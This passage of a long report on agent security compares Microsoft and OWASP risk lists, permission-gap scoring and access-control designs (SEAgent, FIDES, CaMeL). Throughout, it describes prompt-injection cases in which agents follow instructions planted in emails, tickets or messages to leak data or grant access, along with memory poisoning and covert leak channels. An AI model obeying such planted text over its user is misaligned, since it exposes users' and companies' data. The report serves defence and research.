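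Copilot Studio warns makers about only three of the ten settings before they publish an agent, which Microsoft lists as no authentication, maker credentials and sharing with everyone in the organisation. The warning goes to the maker, so a security team has to run the queries to learn about the agent.

### The help-desk agent

In Microsoft's example, a member of a support team builds an agent with simple instructions and an MCP tool that retrieves customer information from the company's database. The builder turns off authentication, reasoning that the agent is "only" shared internally and that the data belongs to employees anyway.

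Neither reason is sound. Without authentication, anyone who has the link can use the agent, including someone outside the company who receives it in a forwarded message. And not every employee is entitled to see all of a company's information. For example, a warehouse employee may have no right to see customers' contracts.

Microsoft says the agent has more than half of the ten risks, but its description clearly supports four. The agent has no authentication, reaches more people than its maker intended, and has an MCP tool connected to internal data. It also almost certainly uses the maker's credentials or another stored sign-in, because a visitor who never signs in has no credentials for the agent to pass to the database. The agent's "simple instructions" may also leave gaps, although a query for agents with no instructions would miss this agent.

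The count can also rise even if no one changes the agent. If the maker leaves the company, the agent loses its owner. If staff stop using it for a month, it becomes dormant, but the link still works.

Microsoft's query for unauthenticated agents found this one, and the obvious first repair is to turn on authentication. That would keep strangers out, but every employee could still read the database through the maker's account, so the company also has to change the credentials or restrict what the tool can request.

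The queries cannot rank such problems by the harm they could do. Maester's *AI agents should avoid using author (maker) authentication for tools*, an automated test for the same setting, always assigns medium severity, whether the tool connects to a weather service or a payroll system.

### Calculating the permission gap

An administrator can get a better ranking by comparing what an agent can access with what its users can access. Suppose the help-desk agent belongs to a company with 400 employees. Its tools can request the six resources below, and the agent's maker can open all of them. Customers can email the help desk, and each email becomes a ticket that the agent may read. The weights are rough judgements of the harm from disclosure, with 9 the most serious.

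| Resource | Agent, with maker credentials | Ordinary employee | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT help articles | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The employee's own tickets | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| List of staff devices | Yes | No | 1 |
| Other people's tickets | Yes | No | 3 |
| Customers' contact details | Yes | No | 3 |
| Customers' contracts and prices | Yes | No | 9 |

The permission gap is what remains after subtracting the employee's resources from the agent's, which here means the last four rows. As before, *A*(*s*) is everything that *s* may access and *T* is everything the agent's tools can request. If *c* is the account whose credentials the agent uses and *u* is a typical invoking user, the weighted gap is

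$$E = k \sum_{r \,\in\, (T \cap A(c)) \setminus A(u)} w_r$$

where *w*ᵣ is the weight of resource *r*. The multiplier *k* is 1 if only trusted staff can write what the agent reads and 2 if outsiders can. The value 2 is arbitrary, but it ranks an agent higher when a stranger might exploit the gap as well as an employee. For the help-desk agent with sign-in turned on,

$$E = 2 \times (1 + 3 + 3 + 9) = 32$$

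The same calculation shows the effect of each repair:

| Configuration | Resources in the gap | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| No sign-in, maker credentials | All six | 36 |
| Sign-in, maker credentials | Four | 32 |
| Sign-in, separate account with no access to customer data | Two | 8 |
| Sign-in, end-user credentials | None | 0 |

With end-user credentials, *c* and *u* are the same person, so the subtraction leaves nothing. But the agent can no longer answer an employee's question from a table that the employee cannot open. A separate account is a compromise that leaves a gap of two resources, the device list and other people's tickets. The company may accept this gap if the agent needs those resources to recognise a known fault.

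Requiring sign-in barely changes the score, although it reduces the agent's possible users from anyone with the link to 400 employees. The formula counts resources but not the people who can reach them, so a reviewer should record the number of people separately. Basing the calculation on a "typical" user can also hide a serious gap, so if guests or contractors can use the agent, the reviewer should repeat it for whichever of them has the fewest rights.

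The zero in the last row is more misleading, because customers can still write tickets that the agent reads. A customer can open none of the six resources except their own ticket. If instructions planted in a ticket work while an ordinary employee is using the agent, they could expose resources with a total weight of 2. If the head of support, who may open everything, is using it, the total is 18. EchoLeak followed this pattern, and the agent never exceeded its user's rights. To find this exposure, the reviewer has to repeat the subtraction with the content author in place of *u*, starting from the rights of the agent's most privileged user.

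The calculation also leaves out documents that the company has already shared too widely, since these count as part of the employee's own access. It covers reading data but not changing or deleting it, and it excludes how often planted instructions succeed and any other agents that this one can call.

### Four conditions for a secure action

The permission gap depends only on access rights. The framework that Siu and colleagues published in March 2026 also considers what the user asked for and where each instruction came from. They argue that no action is secure or insecure in itself, since deleting a file may be what the user wanted or may be an attack. In their framework, an action is secure if it satisfies four properties when the agent takes it.

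| Property | What a reviewer would ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the request allowed, and is the agent still working on it? | An agent told to buy ingredients also buys a pan |
| Action alignment | Does this action serve the request? | An agent asked for recipes looks up medical records |
| Source authorization | Did the instruction come from an authenticated source? | Text on a recipe page chooses which payment card to use |
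| Data isolation | May data from this source go to this destination? | An agent puts a key from test code into a live system |

Different attacks violate different properties. Indirect prompt injection violates source authorization and action alignment. A direct injection, in which a signed-in user tells the agent to ignore its developer's rules, violates task alignment. So does a jailbreak, in which the user requests something the agent should never do for anyone. Memory poisoning can cause a failure long after the attack. For example, a false note that a user has temporary administrator rights may lead the agent to grant access in a later session. Siu and colleagues fitted the attacks documented in 87 papers into this scheme, but they do not claim that the four properties are complete.

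Their formal definition has a flaw. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it reduces to

$$\text{secure} \iff \text{task} \wedge \text{action} \wedge (\text{source} \vee \text{action}) \wedge \text{isolation}$$

The "or" is meant to let an agent follow a recipe from an unauthenticated website. But the formula already requires action alignment, which makes the bracket true in every case that matters, so the source check adds nothing. In the payment card example, buying the ingredients serves the user's request, so the formula accepts the purchase, although Siu and colleagues call it a violation. A reviewer would do better to follow the example than the formula, and insist that only an authenticated user can choose a payment card, a recipient or anything else with serious consequences.

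The confused deputy raises a similar difficulty. Siu and colleagues classify it as a failure of source authorization, but the employee who asks for everyone's salaries has signed in, so in the formula data isolation has to prevent the leak.

Data isolation is also the property a reviewer can best check before an agent goes live. They can list the places the agent reads from and writes to, then look for pairs where someone can read the destination but not the source. In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, the source would have been the restricted ticket, and the destination a new ticket that its low-privileged author could read.

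Checking the other properties requires judging individual actions. The framework describes this work as a set of "oracle functions", ideal tools that would identify which text caused an action, trace that text to its source and decide whether the action served the task. No perfect versions exist, but a reviewer can approximate them by asking the four questions about each call in a sample of logged tool calls.

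Siu and colleagues find some support in AgentDojo's original results for judging actions by their purpose. A detector and a tool filter, which they class as purpose checks, cut the attack success rate by 86% and 88%. Marking outside text or repeating the user's request cut it by at most 28%. The detector also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, and none of these defences was tested against attackers who had adapted to them.

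The framework assumes one agent working for one user. It has no rule for how permissions should pass from one agent to another, so it can't fully describe agent discovery in ServiceNow.

### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community led by a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of common software risks that many security teams use as a baseline. It published its list for agents on 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly defines each risk, and the table below compares these definitions with the closest of the ten misconfigurations.

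| OWASP risk | What happens | Closest misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent | Model-controlled email, missing instructions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely | Direct web requests, model-controlled email |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust | Maker credentials, keys written into the agent |
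| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a tool or other component | Unmaintained MCP tools |
| Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or starts does harm | None |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later work | None |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | None |
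| Human–agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent and approves something unsafe | None |
| Rogue agents | An agent drifts or acts outside its purpose | None |

A designer can use OWASP's list to consider what might go wrong, including failures that no single setting causes, and an administrator can check existing agents against Microsoft's. OWASP's list has no separate entry for dormant or ownerless agents, perhaps because neglect is not itself an attack but makes several of the listed risks worse.

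OWASP's "context poisoning" is narrower than context contamination because it concerns information the agent has stored. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) places EchoLeak under goal hijack rather than context poisoning. It places the GitHub MCP attack under supply chain vulnerabilities, which is harder to justify because nobody had tampered with GitHub's server. Planted text redirected the agent, as in EchoLeak. A company that filed the attack under supply chain might spend its time checking that the server was genuine, which would not have prevented the leak.

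### Logs that stop at the agent

After a leak, investigators need to know who asked for the data. If an agent uses its maker's credentials, the connected service logs the request under the maker's name, though the maker may not have been involved. Giving the agent its own identity corrects that mistake, but the log still doesn't show who asked. Microsoft's unauthenticated help-desk agent is worse, because it doesn't identify its users at all.

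OWASP calls this problem "agent untraceability" in its draft scoring system for agents. One request can pass through several services under different identities, and each service keeps its own log. Unless the entries share an identifier, investigators have to match them by time and guesswork.

Microsoft's logs can help an investigator connect a conversation with a document. Its Purview compliance service records makers' and administrators' changes to Copilot Studio agents, as well as users' interactions with them. Microsoft 365 audit records for Copilot can include an agent's ID and the files it opened, with each file's location and sensitivity label.

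Checking the logs only works if the entries exist. Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft 365 did not generate some of the administrative records for Copilot Studio agents that are listed in Microsoft's documentation. A customer can check for such gaps by making a harmless change to a test agent and looking for the corresponding entry.

IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, would have every participating system record what the user intended and how authority passed from one party to the next, and pass on information that links these records. If an agent followed a planted instruction, even complete records could trace its action back to an innocent employee unless they also identified the document that influenced the agent.

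### Why a CVSS score does not measure a customer's risk

None of Microsoft's ten misconfigurations would normally have a CVSS score, because CVE entries describe flaws in products and these are customers' own settings. A company that tracks only CVEs could therefore have a publicly accessible help-desk agent that doesn't appear on its list of vulnerabilities.

Even for a product flaw, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The NVD publishes base scores, which describe the flaw itself. Each organisation has to supply the environmental metrics that adjust a CVSS score to its own circumstances.

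EchoLeak has two base scores: Microsoft's 9.3 (critical), reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and the NVD's 7.5 (high), given in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both assessments describe an easy attack over a network with a severe loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. Neither score accounts for which files a particular customer's Copilot could open, whether a few routine memos or a law firm's case files.

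OWASP's draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add the deployment to the score. In version 0.8, OWASP starts with a CVSS base score *B* and calculates

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times t\right] \times m$$

*F* is the sum of ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier *t* reflects how far attackers have developed an exploit and is 0.97 by default. The multiplier *m* ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

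A flaw with a base score of 6.0 scores 4.5 (medium) in a closely restricted agent with *F* = 2 and strong protections. The same flaw scores 9.1 (critical) in a highly autonomous agent with *F* = 8 and weak protections. When the deployment adds far more to the score than the flaw does, as when a base score of 2.1 becomes 7.1, OWASP advises companies to concentrate on restricting the agent rather than patching the flaw.

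AIVSS still has no factor for the sensitivity of the data or for the gap between the agent's permissions and its user's. An agent with a fixed account scores 0 for identity, while one that takes on different users' roles can score up to 1. Replacing maker credentials with end-user credentials could therefore raise the AIVSS score slightly, even though it would eliminate the permission gap.

OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores or reading much into small differences, because the scores rank severity but equal gaps between them do not necessarily mean equal differences in severity. The weights in the permission-gap calculation have the same weakness. A fall from 32 to 8 after a change to one agent is informative, but comparing one company's agent at 32 with another's at 36 would reveal little unless the same people had chosen the weights.

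## Access-control designs that limit what a misled agent can do

An agent with no excess access can still misuse the access it needs. Several research groups have therefore designed software that sits between the model and its tools and blocks certain actions regardless of what the model has read. In published tests, three of these designs stopped all or nearly all attacks, but such controls also prevent some legitimate work. By late 2026, companies could use parts of these designs, mainly as experimental options for developers.

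### The NCSC's argument for limiting consequences

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the general case for this approach. It starts from the point made earlier that a language model can't keep commands apart from data as a database can. Detectors, special training and markers around outside text only approximate that separation, so they make attacks less likely but can't rule them out. If software acts on the model's output, a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

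He therefore advises designers to limit what the model's output can trigger. He says a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and he fears AI applications will repeat this history.

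Such measures could still work without a built-in distinction, because a model might learn a very reliable one. Attacks on the best model in the Gray Swan contest rarely succeeded, and David C allows for this possibility by writing that prompt injection "may never" be fully prevented. But the tests with adaptive attackers showed that a low rate of successful attacks does not guarantee that a defence will hold.

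A more serious objection is that the argument concerns the model, while a company deploys a whole system. A parameterised query fixes the database command before inserting the visitor's text as a value, so the database doesn't have to recognise hostile text. Similarly, software around a language model can fix the choice of tools before any model reads outside text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that information-flow controls "provably eliminate" prompt injection if the data labels and policies are correct.

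This objection holds for tasks that a user can specify in advance, but not for tasks where outside text has to determine what happens next. A website visitor never needs to choose the database command, but a manager might ask an assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests. The two sides differ little in practice, since David C recommends the research behind CaMeL, one of the designs described below.

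### What intersecting permissions can and cannot prevent

The simplest rule is that an agent may do only what both it and the invoking user may do. If *A*(*s*) is again everything that *s* may access, the agent can reach

$$A(\text{agent}) \cap A(\text{user})$$

In the earlier finance example, the rule keeps the draft budget out of the warehouse employee's answer because he could not open it himself, even though the agent could. The rule also limits agents working for users with broad access. ServiceNow's role masking is one version of this rule.

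The rule does not restrict the people who write the content an assistant reads, as EchoLeak showed. If an outsider emails the head of finance and the email tells her assistant to fetch the draft budget, the rule permits the fetch because she and the assistant are both allowed to open the file.

David C suggests a stricter rule, which he takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If *C* is the set of people who wrote text in the context, the agent can then reach

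$$A(\text{agent}) \cap A(\text{user}) \cap \bigcap_{c \in C} A(c)$$

Outsiders aren't allowed to open anything inside the company, so the assistant can't open the budget after reading the email. It also can't look up a payment date to answer a supplier's honest question. If the assistant opened the budget before it read the email, the figures are already in its context, and reducing its right to open files doesn't remove them. The rule must therefore also restrict where the assistant can send what it has read.

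### Having a tool and being entitled to use it

Any such rule needs software that checks each tool call before it runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) looked for this check in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services.

Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of three products' public source code and traced what happens after a model requests a tool, to see whether the software checks the values in the request, such as the account and the amount, and refuses the call unless a policy permits them. All three products let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks the values against a policy by default.

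LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name and run it with the inputs the model supplies. LangChain usually checks the format of the inputs first, and developers can add human approval to either. Stripe's toolkit can limit the kinds of action an agent may take, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of customer and amount. The audit did not cover Stripe's hosted MCP server, which may make further checks.

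Mellafe Zuvic also ran a demonstration on a simulated shop, using a fixed tool call in place of a misled model's output. The call changed the account that receives the shop's money to an attacker's. LangChain executed it, and a companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

The demonstration separates two decisions that are easy to confuse. A developer gives an agent a refund tool because some refunds are legitimate. Whether a particular employee may send £500 to a particular account is a separate decision, and a format check can't settle it because it accepts any well-formed account number. Mellafe Zuvic calls the first decision "capability gating" and the second "per-call authorization", using "capability" more loosely than Hardy, for whom each capability covers one specific file. An agent that held a Hardy-style capability for one customer's account could not have redirected the money.

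Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate checks tool calls against an operator's lists of permitted tools, approved values and maximum amounts, and refuses any that fall outside them. In Mellafe Zuvic's own small tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

The published procedure does not depend on who is asking, so an operator would need a separate policy for each kind of user to enforce the intersection rule. It also does not track where information came from. A list of approved recipients would have stopped PipeLeak, but it would not stop an agent from sending one approved customer another customer's prices.

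### Mandatory access control for agents

In most office systems, anyone allowed to read a file can also copy it and pass it on. Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets rules about where information may go, and neither users nor their programs can override them. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea in a framework called SEAgent. They use "privilege escalation" to mean any action beyond the minimum a user's request requires, so their term includes ordinary prompt injection.

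SEAgent works in four steps:

1. Someone labels every tool. The labels record what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. Agents and document databases get simpler labels.
2. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph showing which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of rules. A matching rule can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If no rule matches, the tool runs.
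4. After each request, SEAgent clears the context and the graph. If a later request needs earlier material, SEAgent restores that material together with its recorded history, so planted text does not become trusted by waiting in memory.

One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows from unverified outside text. In AppOmni's ServiceNow experiment, text in a ticket reached the Record Management agent through the categorising agent. The administrator had permission for every step, but the rule could still have blocked the last one if someone had labelled ticket text as unverified and external.

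But labels apply to whole tools, so the same rule would apply to every ticket, including an administrator's own. A help desk would have to set up a separate tool with a low sensitivity label for routine updates, or SEAgent would block much of the help desk's ordinary work.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent got between 68% and 75% of tool calls right, depending on how many tools a task needed, compared with 63% to 79% for the unprotected agent. It wrongly refused only two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment.

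SEAgent's security and usefulness figures come from different tests, so readers can't tell from them how much of AgentDojo's legitimate work it would have blocked. With its memory component on, SEAgent averaged 68.29% on API-Bank, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy problem between agents only in a case study, in which SEAgent stopped a web-search agent from getting another agent to unlock a door.

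### FIDES: labels on the data itself

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels individual pieces of data. Each label has two parts. The integrity part is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES gives the result the stricter label:

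$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

A result that combines two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. FIDES also keeps a label for the planner's context, meaning everything that the model choosing the next action has read.

Ordinary software then checks each tool call against two policies. The trusted-action policy permits a call only if the model generated it in a trusted context. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only to people listed as readers of that data. Kolluri and colleagues apply the first policy to actions with serious consequences. For tools that send data out, they require a call to satisfy at least one of the two policies, so that a user can still deliberately share something confidential.

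These policies would be very restrictive on their own, because a single email from a stranger would make the context untrusted for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A separate, quarantined model can read the text but has no tools. If a user wants three emails summarised and sent to a colleague, the quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable, and the planner passes that variable to the sending tool without reading it.

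Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email contains. The planner can query the quarantined model for a yes or no, such as whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no cannot carry new instructions. The planner can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

### An email task that FIDES blocks

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which nobody intends a leak. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The table traces the labels when the planner reads both emails directly and FIDES treats email text as untrusted.

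| Step | Context | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads Priya's email | Untrusted | Alex, Priya |
| The agent reads Marco's email | Untrusted | Alex |
| The agent drafts a reply to Marco | Untrusted | Alex |

The agent has permission to read both emails and to write to Marco, but the system blocks it when it tries to send the reply, because the context is untrusted and Marco is not on the list of readers. The same check would apply if Marco had planted instructions asking for the figures. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the list would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply without asking Alex.

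Hiding both emails in variables could weaken this protection. The context would stay trusted, so a reply would satisfy the trusted-action policy even if the quarantined model had included Priya's figures. Costa and colleagues assume that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is intentional, but Alex never asked the agent to share the figures. Requiring every outgoing message to satisfy both policies would close this gap but cause more refusals.

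FIDES also treats an answer shown to the user as harmless by default. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in such an answer, so a developer would have to add a check on answers. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, which would have covered EchoLeak's image.

### How well FIDES performed

With GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an agent without FIDES and never against one with FIDES and its policies on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected and excluded them. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself.

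Without attacks, the unprotected agent completed about 82% of AgentDojo's user tasks and FIDES about 52%, when the published results are weighted by the number of tasks in each set. The completion rate fell least in the office workspace, from 75.0% to 59.0%, and most in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%. Better models can recover some of this loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

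Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES, because many real agents must ask a person before every consequential action. With the model o3-mini, an agent under that rule finished 24.3% of tasks without human help, while FIDES finished 50.1%. The number of approvals in completed tasks, averaged over five runs, was 48.2 under that rule and 18.8 with FIDES. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1% of tasks without human help. It adds information about labels and policies to the model's instructions so that the model can plan around them.

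These results assume that people refuse malicious requests when asked, but most testers in Anthropic's study did not. Asking people less often may still help if they give each request more attention.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads outside text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) also separates a planner from a quarantined model, following a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent retrieves any outside text. Suppose the purchasing manager wants the delivery date in a supplier's latest email sent to the warehouse. The plan might look like this:

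```
email = read_latest_email(from="Northgate Supplies")
date  = quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)
send_email(to="warehouse", body=date)
```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the email but can only return a value for `date`. Planted instructions could make that date wrong, but they can't change the recipient or add a step that searches the mailbox, because the program already specifies the recipient and the steps.

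The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Before each tool runs, a policy written as a Python function checks the call and its tags, then allows or blocks it. For example, the manager might ask for a reply to an address given in the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, shows that such an address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it, so a policy can block confidential data from being sent there.

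Ji and colleagues tested the limits of a fixed plan in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL followed the correct plan with the false ID, giving that person access. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have blocked both the attacker and the owner's genuine request. SEAgent's rule against sensitive actions based on unverified outside text would have had the same effect.

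*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL's first version had a completion rate of 67%. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted input as equally risky.

| Design | Attacks on AgentDojo | Legitimate work |
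|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 0% succeeded, against 39.14% without it | 68–75% of API-Bank tool calls correct, against 63–79% without it |
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | None succeeded, against 152 without it | About 52% of AgentDojo tasks, against 82% without it |
| CaMeL, first version | Nearly all failed | 67% of AgentDojo tasks |

The researchers used different models, policies and measures of useful work, so the rows are not a ranking. The zeros show that the policies covered the attacks in the benchmark, not that the systems are perfectly secure. Unlike a classifier, these controls don't depend on recognising an attacker's wording, so rephrasing an instruction is not enough alone to get past them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL as an exception to "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

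CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts. If a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer, CaMeLoT can reject a plan with no approval step and return it to the model for repair. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make this check possible, so it may also reject some safe plans.

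### Labels, policies and refused work

Someone has to supply the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted whenever an AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels and people correct them. A labeling mistake, such as marking customers' form entries as trusted, can remove the protection entirely.

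CaMeL also needs a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. *SPA* (2026) points out that the security guarantee of richer policies like these depends on each policy's author writing it correctly and completely.

The designs work least well on tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks in this category but 43.8% of its banking tasks, many of which involve reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocks the agent from scheduling a payment based on such a file because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. A FIDES planner can still read the file and continue with whatever actions remain available, whereas CaMeL's plan can't change in response to the file.

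Prudentia offers a compromise called endorsement, in which a person declares a piece of text trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But security then depends heavily on that one decision. In the Azure DevOps attack, the web page did not display the planted text, so a reviewer who endorsed the visible text would have endorsed the attack too.

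Some refusals serve no purpose. In one Slack task, the planner fetched a list of channels it did not need, and because the list was untrusted, FIDES restricted the rest of the task. *APPA* (2026) describes software that responds to a refusal by looking for an approval or earlier step that would make the call acceptable. This could let some legitimate work continue without relaxing the labels.

Even a correct policy lets small amounts of information leak. FIDES controls the data in a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice to make it. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL, through the number of times a step repeats, its timing and its error messages. These are the covert channels that Microsoft listed after EchoLeak. They usually carry much less data than an email or a web address, but a few bits can matter if the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no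 question.

### What had reached products by late 2026

FIDES has come closest to general use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a developer toolkit. Developers have to turn FIDES on and label their data sources. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats that tool's results as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.

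Microsoft and GitHub also added experimental support to Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but only for some of the tools in GitHub's MCP server. The server can now label its results on request, marking public issues as untrusted and private repositories as private. These labels let the agent block the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

However, the server also marks everything in a private repository as trusted, so its marking would not help against an insider like the contributor in the Azure DevOps attack.

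GitHub's Agentic Workflows run agents automatically on software projects. GitHub says a filter removes issues, comments and pull requests from insufficiently trusted authors before the model sees them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system also compares labels whenever an agent reads or writes. The filter is simple and deterministic, but it can't exclude strangers when the agent's job is to sort bug reports from the public.

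In Google's Chrome browser, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic reviews the agent's proposed actions. Google says CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired it. According to Google Cloud, the critic in the business version receives only information about the proposed action and can veto it. This keeps web pages' text away from the critic, but a model still makes the decision, so the critic lacks the guarantee that CaMeL gets from fixed plans and ordinary software.

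None of these announcements adds the controls to Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio, Agentforce or Now Assist. The nearest equivalent for office data is an open-source gateway that Microsoft released for experiments. It adds labels and policies to selected Work IQ tools, which connect agents to services such as email and Teams. To add another server, a developer has to describe the format of every tool's results, write a function that carries the labels through, and choose or write a policy.
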